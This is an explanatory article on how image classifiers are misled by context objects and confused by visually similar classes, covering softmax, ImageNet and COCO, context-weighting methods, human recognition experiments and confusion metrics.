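# Sensitivity of image classifiers to context objects and visually similar classes

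## How an image classifier assigns one label to a scene

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name from a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or container ship. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights using a large collection of example images. Classifiers are highly accurate on standard tests, but some of their remaining errors follow a pattern. A classifier can return the wrong name because other things in the scene influence its prediction, or because the object looks like something from a different class.

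The *target object* is the object that the correct label names. A *context object* is any other recognisable object in the same picture, and the *background* is everything outside the target object, including context objects and scenery. In a photo of a malamute leaping for a frisbee in a park, the dog is the target object and the frisbee is a context object. Two classes are *visually similar* when their members look alike enough to cause mix-ups, as with malamutes and huskies, which are both thick-furred sled dogs.

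### From pixels to a label

A digital photo is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. That makes 1.44 million numbers, and nothing in them marks the boundary between, for example, a dog and the lawn it is standing on.

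The classifier turns this grid into one score per class, called a *logit*. In the simplest design, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with a separate set of weights for every class. A deep network puts many layers of computation in between, but its last step is usually the same kind of weighted sum. Logits can be negative and can add up to anything, so a function called *softmax* converts them into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

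$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and the sum runs over all classes. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and the classifier predicts that class.

An imaginary classifier with three classes receives two photos of the malamute. The dog looks the same in both, but in the second a person reaches for the frisbee, and the frisbee logit is higher.

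| Class | Logit, dog and frisbee | Share | Logit, person reaching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 4.0 | 46% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Husky | 3.8 | 37% | 3.8 | 27% |
| Frisbee | 3.0 | 17% | 4.2 | 40% |

The label changes from malamute to frisbee even though the malamute logit is the same in both photos. Malamute's probability fell only because the probabilities must add up to 100%. *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter on the method, shows that the ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Malamute is therefore 1.22 times as probable as husky in both photos, and the frisbee reduces both breeds' probabilities by the same proportion.

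The presence of a visually similar class also affects the label. In the second photo, the two breeds together still hold 60% of the probability, so the label would be "dog" if they were counted as one class. The classifier picks "frisbee" because each breed alone has a lower probability than frisbee.

In this example, context changes the answer only by raising the logit of a competing class. In a real photo, the reaching person could also directly raise or lower the logit of the correct class, malamute, because a network computes every logit from the whole image.

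Training uses the same probabilities. For each example image, the procedure computes a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class. With "malamute" as the label, the penalty is 0.78 for the first photo and 1.11 for the second. A training step on the first photo raises the malamute logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, in a ratio of 37 for husky to 17 for frisbee. The procedure therefore treats the frisbee's score as an error even though the picture contains a frisbee, because a single label can't record both objects.

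### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test images on which the prediction matches the label. *Top-1* accuracy requires the highest-scoring class to be the labelled one, while *top-5* accuracy only requires the labelled class to be among the five highest-scoring classes.

The looser measure, top-5, compensates for incomplete labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly competition with more than a million photos, too many for the organisers to label every object in each, so they labelled one object per photo. If a photo labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program has no way to determine which of the two the label names. Allowing five guesses removes most of this unfairness. Top-1 and top-5 ranked the competing programs in the same order, so the organisers used only top-5 from 2012.

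That agreement concerns the ranking of whole programs, but the choice of measure matters a great deal for individual errors. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes is given the malamute photo and its prediction flips to frisbee. This is an error under top-1 but a success under top-5, as long as malamute is still in the first five. The same is true when malamute and husky swap places. Top-1 therefore detects both kinds of interference, although it also counts some answers that are true of the picture as errors.

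### One label or several

Softmax builds in the assumption that each image belongs to exactly one class, as in *single-label* classification. In *multi-label* classification, the program decides on each class separately, so an image can receive several labels or none. It usually does this with the sigmoid function, which converts each logit $o$ into a separate probability, $1/(1+e^{-o})$.

If a multi-label classifier produced the logits in the table, malamute and husky would each get about 98% in both photos, while frisbee would rise from 95% to 99%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would output all three labels for both photos. The frisbee would no longer displace the dog, but the husky label would still be wrong. Deciding on each label separately therefore removes the competition between objects that are both present, but it does not reduce confusion between similar classes or prevent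 context from changing the malamute's own logit.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure of such outputs, so researchers often report the *F1 score* instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the program found). For the malamute photo, two of the three output labels are right and no right label is missing, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of objects outside their usual context, uses F1 with the 50% threshold for one of its classifiers.

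### ImageNet and COCO

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from two collections of photos. One is ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images. In most research, the name refers to the subset used in the ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one label. To build it, the organisers searched the web for each class name and paid online workers to confirm that the photos contained the object. They told the workers to accept photos regardless of clutter or the number of objects shown. An ImageNet label therefore means that the object is present, but many images would also fit other labels. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling errors.

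In 2012 the organisers also replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. This brought the number of breeds to 120.

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted the COCO (Common Objects in Context) dataset to show ordinary cluttered scenes. A web search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got pictures that also contained many other things. Workers then outlined every object that belonged to a listed category, except in dense crowds, where they outlined some objects individually and the rest together. The team planned 91 categories but released 80, leaving out hats, shoes, mirrors and windows among others, so some objects in COCO's scenes are unlabelled.

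A COCO photo contains 3.5 categories and 7.7 separate objects on average. Only 10% of COCO photos show a single category, against more than 60% in the fully annotated part of ImageNet. COCO is therefore the better source for studying context objects, because researchers can count how often a dog appears with a frisbee or with a spoon. ImageNet is better suited to testing similar classes such as malamutes and huskies, because COCO has one class for all dogs, but ImageNet's single labels don't record context objects such as the frisbee.

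### The kinds of model

The 2012 competition was also the turning point for neural networks. A team from the University of Toronto entered a *convolutional network* with 60 million weights and got the top-5 answer wrong on 16.4% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to those records, so each position covers a larger area of the picture with each layer. Many of these networks, including the widely used ResNet-50, finish by averaging over all positions, which mixes the lawn and the frisbee in with the dog.

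A *Vision Transformer* (ViT) cuts the image into square patches instead. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the base size and 16 for the patch width in pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, and every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others. Information about the frisbee can therefore reach the dog's patches from the first layer on. An extra list that doesn't represent a patch, the *CLS token*, accumulates a summary of the whole image, which the last layer uses to compute the logits.

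An *embedding* is a list of numbers taken from inside a network, and an *encoder* is a network that produces embeddings. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) use this in *Topological structure of complex predictions* to map a classifier's behaviour. They link each image's embedding to its nearest neighbours and compare the predictions for linked images.

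An encoder can learn without labels through *self-supervised* training, which builds a task from the images themselves. In DINOv2, for example, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly changing "teacher" network on other views of the same picture. The resulting encoder has no list of classes, so researchers usually get class scores by adding a *linear probe*, a single layer of weighted sums trained on the encoder's embeddings while the encoder stays frozen. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which changes the encoder too. With DINOv3, the successor model, Gairola and colleagues report an F1 of 74.6% on COCO for a linear probe and 81.9% after fine-tuning. A probe is better for diagnosis because, even when it makes errors, it uses only features that the encoder already had.

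Architecture and training method are separate choices. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), which compares vision models with brain recordings, includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and MoCo-v1, which has the same architecture but was trained without labels. By contrast, a supervised convolutional network and a self-supervised Vision Transformer differ in both architecture and training method.

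CLIP and its relatives learn from pictures with captions. They have one encoder for images and one for text. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes the procedure, training takes a batch of *N* image–caption pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that each image scores highest with its own caption and each caption with its own image. To classify, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a malamute", and the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding wins. This is *zero-shot* classification, because it needs no labelled training images for the classes in question. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives the formula, which is softmax again:

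$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s' \cos(i,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s' \cos(i,\,t_j)}}$$

The logit of class $k$ is the cosine similarity between the image embedding $i$ and the text embedding $t_k$, multiplied by a scale $s'$ that the model learns in training. With a scale of 100, similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 become logits of 30 and 29, which makes the first class 2.7 times as probable as the second. Small shifts in the image embedding can therefore change the predicted label, and that embedding has to match captions that may describe the whole scene.

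*Multimodal language models*, which accept images and reply in text, have no fixed list of classes, so their scores depend on how their replies are converted into classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 31,250 ImageNet photos in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 43.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes and any reply off the list counted as wrong. Mapping those replies to the nearest class name raised the score to 52.7%. The model scored 62.0% with similar mapping and no list in the prompt.

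The choice of wrong answers also affects accuracy. When the researchers offered four options per photo, accuracy on the same photos was 10–15% lower when the wrong options came from classes that another model tends to confuse with the right one than when they were random. GPT-4o, the best multimodal model in the study, reached 76.4%, compared with 90.1% for the best conventional classifier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score doesn't indicate how well the multimodal models of late 2026 would perform.

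Any of these models might return "frisbee" or "husky" for the malamute, and overall accuracy would count the two errors alike. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of image (*subgroup accuracy*) shows some of the difference, but a low score on dogs with frisbees still does not identify what caused the errors.

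## What context is, and when using it is a mistake

Context is anything in an image that carries information about the target object without being part of it. For the malamute in the park, this includes the frisbee, the lawn and the fact that the dog is several times larger than the frisbee. A classifier could use any of these, and it is useful to distinguish them.

*Co-occurrence* is the tendency of particular objects to appear together, as dogs and frisbees do. It is the easiest part of context to measure, by counting how often pairs of classes appear together in COCO images. A score called NPMI compares this count with the count expected by chance. *Scenery* is the setting, such as grass, snow or a kitchen. An object's *usual size and position* are relative to the rest of the scene. For example, a fire hydrant usually stands on the pavement and is smaller than a car.

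These relations are regular enough to remain visible when many photos are averaged. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, averaged hundreds of photos with the same kind of object at the centre. In the keyboard average, a monitor and a table appear around the keyboard, although nobody selected the photos because they contained those objects. The fire hydrant average has a less distinct background, but the hydrant still stands on a ground plane.

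In *Scene Perception*, the psychologists Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) divided context more finely, into five relations that a scene can violate. A hydrant violates probability if it is in a kitchen, position if it is on top of a mailbox, size if it is larger than a building, support if it floats in the air, and interposition if the building behind it shows through.

Experiments often change several parts of context at once. Painting out the frisbee removes a co-occurring object and a clue to the dog's size, but leaves the lawn. Cropping the photo to the dog removes nearly all of the surroundings but also makes the dog larger in the classifier's input, so a better score on the crop doesn't prove that the surroundings lowered the score on the full photo.

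### Using context, relying on it and being misled by it

A classifier *uses* context when the surroundings affect its scores. It *relies* on context for a given photo when it gets the label right but would get it wrong without those surroundings. It is *misled* by context when it gets the label wrong but would get it right in neutral surroundings. In the first malamute photo, some of the probability went to the frisbee but the label was still correct, so the classifier used context without being misled. It was misled in the second photo, where the label changed.

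Reliance on context is hard to notice because it produces correct answers. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photos in which camels always stand on sand and cows always stand on grass. A classifier that used only the ground could label every training photo correctly, along with every test photo from the same source, but it would misclassify a cow on a beach.

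Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a network learns a rule that works on its training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the cross-entropy loss falls whenever the probability of the labelled class rises, whether the pixels responsible belong to a cow or to the grass around it. A shortcut can also rely on the object itself, for instance if a network identifies an animal by its fur texture and ignores its shape. Using context isn't a harmful shortcut if the relation between object and surroundings also holds where people use the classifier.

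Networks learn a lot from an object's surroundings. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) found in *Object Recognition with and without Objects* that networks could predict an object's class quite well from photos with the object removed. In a comparison on 127 ImageNet classes, people were better than the networks at naming objects without their backgrounds, but much worse at naming them from the background alone.

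### The argument for ignoring the surroundings

Many researchers treat any dependence on surroundings as a fault to remove. Their case has four steps.

1. The label names the target object, not the scene.
2. Changing the surroundings does not change what the object is. A cheetah in snow is still a cheetah.
3. So two photos of the same object have the same correct label, whatever surrounds it.
4. If a change of surroundings changes a classifier's answer, the classifier is wrong on at least one of the photos. Its answer should therefore not depend on the surroundings.

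*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) describes two families of methods that follow this reasoning. One focuses training on the object, using outlines or maps of the important pixels. The other changes the backgrounds of the training images so that no background predicts a class.

The first three steps are sound as long as it is clear which object the label names, but the last step goes too far. A changed answer implies an error somewhere, yet a classifier that ignored context would not necessarily make fewer errors. The classifier's only input is pixels, and the same pixels may fit several objects.

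Oliva and Torralba illustrate this with a blurred street scene in which people see a car and a pedestrian. The "pedestrian" is the car's blob rotated by 90 degrees, and neither blob is identifiable alone. A program that looked only at an ambiguous blob would have to label it the same way everywhere, so it would be wrong whenever the blob was a different object. Ignoring context therefore also guarantees errors when the object is small, blurred or hidden.

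### Weighing looks against surroundings

The two kinds of evidence can be combined as odds. Suppose a spotted cat is standing in snow, and its looks favour cheetah over snow leopard by 3 to 1. In the training photos, however, snow leopards appear in snow 20 times as often as cheetahs do. Multiplying the odds gives

$$\frac{P(\text{cheetah})}{P(\text{snow leopard})} = \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{3}{20}$$

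so the probability of cheetah is 3/23, or 13%. With a clearer view, the animal's looks might favour cheetah by 100 to 1. The odds are then 100 to 20, and cheetah gets 83%. The snow still lowers the probability, from 99%, but no longer decides the label. In this example the label changes where the looks favour cheetah by exactly 20 to 1.

The result is accurate only if the figure of 20 is. If the photo comes from South Africa, which has no wild snow leopards, the frequencies in the training photos don't apply. Even if the two animals were equally common in snow there, the weaker view would give cheetah a probability of 75% instead of 13%. Context should therefore decide the label only when the visual evidence is weak and the assumed frequencies hold where the model is used.

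The multiplication is also correct only if the score for looks leaves out the surroundings. Suppose the looks alone favour cheetah by 100 to 1, but a network that scored the whole photo has already reduced this to 5 to 1 because of the snow. Applying the 20 to 1 for snow again gives odds of 1 to 4, which lowers the probability of cheetah from 83% to 20%.

Janouskova and colleagues discuss three pictures that test these distinctions. One shows a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden. The species eats mostly plants, so the setting helps to identify it. A classifier that needs the setting to identify the bear is relying on context, which is appropriate here.

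Another picture shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. If a classifier labels a crop of the animal "cheetah" but the whole photo "snow leopard", the context has misled it. If it still labels the whole photo "cheetah", but with a somewhat lower probability than for the crop, it has used the context without being misled, even though the snow was evidence for the wrong animal.

ChatGPT generated the last picture when asked for a dolphin on the moon. An image generator can put any object in any setting, so how often an object appears in a setting in photographs doesn't help identify it here. The only useful evidence of the dolphin's class is its own shape, so the argument for ignoring the surroundings is correct in this case.

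### Combining the object with the whole scene

Janouskova and colleagues built a method that is meant to use context only when it helps, and that doesn't require retraining the classifier. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score $w$ for how clearly it contains one. The classifier then labels the contents of each box, and separately the whole image, with a confidence $p$ equal to its highest softmax probability. The method keeps the box with the largest product $w \times p$. It outputs that box's label if the product is larger than the whole image's confidence times the highest $w$, and otherwise outputs the label for the whole image.

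Choosing the more confident of CLIP's predictions for a tight crop and the whole photo can give the correct label, as two photos show. CLIP labelled the crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole photo "car" with 80%. It labelled the crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole photo "tennis ball" with 89%.

In the cheetah example, the rule gives context less weight than the odds calculation does. If the box scores are equal and the classifier's confidence matches the odds, the method answers "cheetah" once the animal's looks favour it by about 4.5 to 1, instead of 20 to 1. At 3 to 1 it still wrongly answers "snow leopard", because the classifier gives cheetah 75% on the crop and snow leopard 87% on the whole image. The method cannot check whether the frequencies behind that 87% apply.

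The researchers tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network, and SigLIP2, an image–text model similar to CLIP. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, except for ObjectNet, where some images have more than one accepted label.

| Test images | ConvNeXt: whole | Crop | Combined | SigLIP2: whole | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
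| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

Hard ImageNet has 15 classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains natural photos selected because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. Cropping helps ConvNeXt on the unusual images but hurts both models on Hard ImageNet. In most rows, the combination is close to or above the better of the two.

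Better handling of context does not explain all of the gains. The researchers note that some of the improvement comes from having two predictions to choose from. Magnification probably matters too. Cutting off the edges of each photo raised ConvNeXt's score on ObjectNet to 37.5%, almost as high as finding the object did, but on ImageNet-A the score only reached 13.8%. Borji had earlier found that cropping ObjectNet photos to the object raised the accuracy of six networks by about 20–30%, and for bananas from 27% to 70%. Magnification may explain part of that improvement as well.

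Janouskova and colleagues attribute the losses on Hard ImageNet to the detector, which sometimes boxes the wrong thing. Their follow-up suggests that the classifier's reliance on context also contributed. When they used the correct label to guide the detector, the unmodified ConvNeXt's accuracy on the crops fell from 76.4% to 66.3%, as one would expect if the network had relied on surroundings that the looser or misplaced boxes left in. After they fine-tuned the network on crops, it reached 80.9% with the guided boxes, and 85.5% when these were combined with the whole image.

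Classifiers that use the background as a shortcut can fail badly when the background changes, as results on the Spawrious dataset show. Its training images pair each dog breed with one type of background, and its test images change the pairing. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on the test images when fine-tuned on whole images and 94.3% when fine-tuned on crops. The combined method scored 83.0%, 11 points lower than crops alone, because it let the misleading backgrounds back in. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, however. SigLIP2, without training on these images, scored 95.3% on the whole pictures.

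Fungi are the opposite case, because many species grow only in certain places. Fine-tuning on crops reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy on a large fungus dataset from 47.6% to 45.0%, and combining raised it to 48.2%. Another experiment adjusted the scores using written records of each specimen's habitat. This raised a larger ConvNeXt's accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% with whole images, and from 44.0% to 48.2% with crops. The slightly bigger gain with crops fits the point about counting the surroundings twice, although records of the material each fungus grew on did not follow this pattern.

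Another approach averages the two answers instead of choosing one. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a network that estimates its confidence $p$ in a prediction made from the object alone. It gives that prediction a weight of $p$ and the prediction made from the whole scene a weight of $1-p$. On the smallest objects in normal surroundings, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 13% for a network given only the crop. But a mismatched background still lowered its accuracy even on the largest objects, to 66% from 83% with almost no surroundings.

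### What people do

Biederman and colleagues showed 96 students 247 drawn scenes. On each trial, a student read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for a second eye movement. A dot then marked one position, and the student said whether the named object had been there. Students missed 24.9% of objects in normal relations to the scene and 45.0% of those that violated at least one relation. Sensitivity, or *d′*, compares correct "yes" answers with false ones and is zero for guessing. It fell from 1.62 with no violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

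Among the single violations, wrong size made an object hardest to find, while a background showing through the object had no effect. A normal object was no harder to find when something else in the scene was out of place. The students had therefore understood the scene and had trouble only with the object that didn't fit. Relations between objects also matter. Bar and Ullman (1996) found in *Spatial context in recognition* that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in proper positions relative to each other.

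Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued that such results might come from guessing. Someone told to look for a hydrant may say "yes" to any street scene, without having seen one. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains that Biederman and colleagues found more false alarms for objects that suited the scene, but pooled the false alarms when computing *d′*. This made sensitivity look too high for expected objects and too low for unexpected ones. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* reports that later researchers mostly asked people to type the object's name instead.

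Asking people to name the object removes the advance hint, but they can still guess from the scene. This objection matters more for theories of how perception works than for judging classifiers, because a good guess from the surroundings is the best choice under the odds calculation when the object is unclear.

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) used the naming method in ten experiments with 80 people each, on COCO photos of 55 kinds of object. In most of the experiments, a box marked the target's position and the photo then appeared for 200 milliseconds. With everything outside the box removed, accuracy ranged from 14% for the smallest objects to 67% for the largest. Showing the full photo multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, but only by 1.1 for the largest. Context therefore helped most when the object itself provided little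 information, as the odds calculation would predict.

The useful information in the surroundings was fairly coarse. Moderately blurring them did not affect accuracy, nor did cutting the photo into four pieces and shuffling them, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces reduced it. Replacing the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics didn't help and slightly lowered accuracy, so people were not just responding to colour or pattern.

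The researchers also pasted objects into other photos, some from the same class as the object and some from a different class. Bomatter and colleagues report people's percent accuracy at four object sizes, measured in degrees of visual field.

| Object size | Original photo | Pasted, matching scene | Pasted, mismatched scene | Almost no surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
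| 1.75–2.25° | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| 3.5–4.5° | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 7–9° | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |

At every object size, results were worse with a mismatched scene than with almost no scene. Pasting itself does some harm because it leaves unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes, so the fairest comparison is between the two pasted columns. The mismatch lowers results by 13 points for the smallest objects and 12 for the largest, with larger drops for sizes in between.

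Bomatter and colleagues avoided pasting by building scenes in a 3D simulation of furnished flats. They produced 15,773 images of 36 kinds of object, and collected about 67,000 answers from people on these and the pasted images. Lifting an object 25 centimetres into the air or moving it to an unlikely place made it harder to name. Enlarging it two to four times also reduced accuracy, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Small objects that were both floating and in an unlikely place were much harder to name than the same kind of object on a plain grey or noisy background.

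The accuracy of Bomatter and colleagues' network correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89 across 12 combinations of condition and object size. A version of the network that used only the object had the same correlation, so this is weak evidence that the network handles context as people do.

Context can thus mislead people too. When they see an image for only 200 milliseconds, they are less accurate on mismatched scenes even if the object is large, although according to the odds calculation the surroundings should have little influence when the object is clearly visible. Longer viewing might reduce this loss of accuracy, but these experiments did not test it with mismatched scenes.

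## Visually similar classes and how confusions between them are scored

In the first malamute photo, the most likely wrong answer was husky, a similar-looking breed, with 37% of the probability. Counting such errors across ImageNet's thousand classes requires a rule for which classes look alike, and the rules in use can give different results. Some are based on a model's mistakes or weights, some on a tree of word meanings, and some on the judgement of a person or a language model.

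The ImageNet classes siamang and chimpanzee make a good test because both animals are tailless apes with black hair, but chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to siamangs, which are gibbons.

### Deciding which classes look alike

One rule is to count mistakes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, define the *confusion rate* from class $k$ to class $l$ as the share of class-$k$ images that a model labels $l$:

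$$CR_{k\to l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k} I[f(x)=l]$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of test images of class $k$, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and $I$ is 1 when the prediction is $l$ and 0 otherwise. A *confusion matrix* shows the counts for all pairs at once, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. These are imaginary results for 100 photos of each of three apes:

| True class | Siamang | Gibbon | Chimpanzee | Any other class |
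|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamang | 70 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Gibbon | 10 | 82 | 3 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee | 4 | 1 | 90 | 5 |

The confusion rate from siamang to chimpanzee is 16%, but only 4% in the other direction. Resemblance works both ways, so it can't alone explain the difference. The model might favour "chimpanzee" because it was trained on more chimpanzee photos. Confusion rates also include errors caused by the surroundings. If a model labels malamutes "ski" because of the snow, the rate from malamute to ski goes up, even though the two look nothing alike.

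Another rule compares the weights in a network's final layer, which has one list of weights per class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, treat each list as the network's template for the class, because a class scores highest when the output of the previous layer points in the same direction as its weights. The similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is then the cosine between their weight vectors:

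$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the templates point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the cosine for siamang and chimpanzee is high, most features that raise one logit also raise the other. Unlike the confusion rate, the cosine is the same in both directions. Computing it also doesn't require people to judge almost 500,000 pairs of ImageNet classes. The similarities barely differed among the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested.

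Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, subtract the cosine from 1 to get a distance, then put the distances from ten ImageNet classifiers on a common scale and average them. The averaged distance places hens close to other birds, coral reefs close to marine animals and holsters close to weapons. A holster does not look much like a gun, but photos of holsters often show one. The distance therefore probably reflects which things appear together as well as which look alike, so it may not cleanly separate the two kinds of interference.

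The distance between two classes also depends on the network. Bersch and colleagues trained new final layers on three frozen self-supervised encoders, and the resulting distances had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.56 with the ten-classifier average. When they instead compared the photos of two classes directly, using DINOv2 embeddings, the correlation was 0.43. They have not tested whether their distance matches human judgements.

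WordNet, the database of English word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes, provides a rule for comparing classes without using images. It arranges nouns in a tree, with general terms above specific ones. "Chimpanzee" is under "great ape", "siamang" and "gibbon" are under "lesser ape", and both groups are under "ape". The siamang is therefore closer to other gibbons, even those with pale fur, than to the chimpanzee.

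A common way to turn such a tree into a number is *Wu–Palmer similarity*. It uses the *lowest common ancestor*, which is the most specific term that covers both classes:

$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the lowest common ancestor}}{\text{depth of } i + \text{depth of } j}$$

The similarity score depends on which levels the tree includes. In a biological tree with six ranks, from phylum down to species, siamangs and chimpanzees share the top three (phylum, class and order), so their similarity is 2 × 3 / (6 + 6), or 0.5. A siamang and a lemur also score 0.5, because none of the six ranks separates apes from other primates.

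For objects, WordNet similarity can be even further from visual similarity. Kirichenko and colleagues give a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.19 for a coffee mug and a cup, but 0.59 for a bath towel and a pillow. Mopuri and colleagues describe an attack that made tiny changes to the pixels in an image of a mixing bowl, after which a network relabelled it "eggnog". A mixing bowl is a utensil and eggnog is a drink, but photos of eggnog usually include a bowl-like container.

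A person looking at photos would probably say that siamangs and chimpanzees look similar. A language model given only the names must rely on what it learned from text, including that siamangs are gibbons. Its answer may therefore be based on ancestry even when the prompt asks about appearance.

CLIP can also confuse classes because of their names. Its text embeddings act as the final layer's weight vectors, so the cosine formula can be applied to them. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. If both use the prompt "a photo of a crane", the cosine is 1 and CLIP cannot tell them apart. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues found that ambiguous words and compound names led CLIP models of several sizes to rely on unintended features (*From What to How*, 2025).

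### Scores from a confusion matrix

Top-1 accuracy comes from the diagonal of the matrix. For the three apes it is 242 of 300 photos, or 81%.

Accuracy on a chosen pair uses only photos of those two classes. When the model may answer with any class, it labels 160 of the 200 siamang and chimpanzee photos correctly, or 80%. Of the 40 errors, 20 confuse the two species and 20 name some other class. A forced choice compares only the pair's two logits, so the first 20 photos stay wrong, but the other 20 now go to one of the two species and may become correct. Accuracy would then be between 80% and 90%. Two studies can therefore report different pair accuracies for the same model.

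Researchers can also merge similar classes and count any answer within the group as correct. Merging the three ape classes raises accuracy from 81% to 95%.

The gain in accuracy from merging a group of classes measures how much of the error comes from confusing those classes with each other. Suppose a classifier has 70% top-1 accuracy on a test set, and 95% when all dog breeds count as one class. The 25-point gain comes from dogs labeled as the wrong breed, so confusions between breeds account for 83% of the errors (25 of 30 points).

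Visual similarity may not account for all of those 25 points. A classifier that labeled every dog in snow "husky" would also gain from merging the breeds, although the snow caused its errors. On dog photos, merging also raises the accuracy of random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 0.1% to 12%, because any of the 120 breeds then counts as correct.

The predicted label can also depend on when the classes are merged. In the second malamute photo, adding up the breeds' probabilities before choosing the top class gives "dog", but merging after the prediction leaves the label as "frisbee".

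### Sorting confusions by meaning and overlap

Kirichenko and colleagues put context objects and similar classes into one scheme. They started from a side effect of random cropping, a standard method that trains a network on a random piece of each image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and keeps the original label. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with ten different minimum crop sizes. Lowering the minimum from 60% to 8% raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but on the 50 classes that small crops hurt most, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.9%.

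To find out why, they looked at which wrong answers had become more frequent, and sorted the pairs of classes by two properties. One was closeness of meaning, from WordNet and from *word vectors*, which are embeddings of the class names. The other was overlap, the share of photos fitting one class that also fit the other, according to labels that people had rechecked. One pair of each type shows how the numbers look:

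| Pair | Type | WordNet similarity | Word-vector similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglass, sunglasses | Ambiguous | 0.64 | 0.84 | 87% |
| Seashore, sandbar | Co-occurring | 0.57 | 0.69 | 64% |
| Frying pan, wok | Fine-grained | 0.92 | 0.72 | 9% |
| Bath towel, pillow | Unrelated | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0% |

Ambiguous classes are practically the same thing under two names, so most confusions between them are not real errors. Co-occurring classes are different things that appear in the same photos, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, the flat cap worn with it. Training on small crops can worsen confusion between co-occurring classes, because a crop labeled "academic gown" may contain only the cap, which teaches the network to predict "academic gown" for a cap alone. It can also worsen confusion between fine-grained classes, because a crop may contain only a part that both have,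 such as the handle of a pan or wok.

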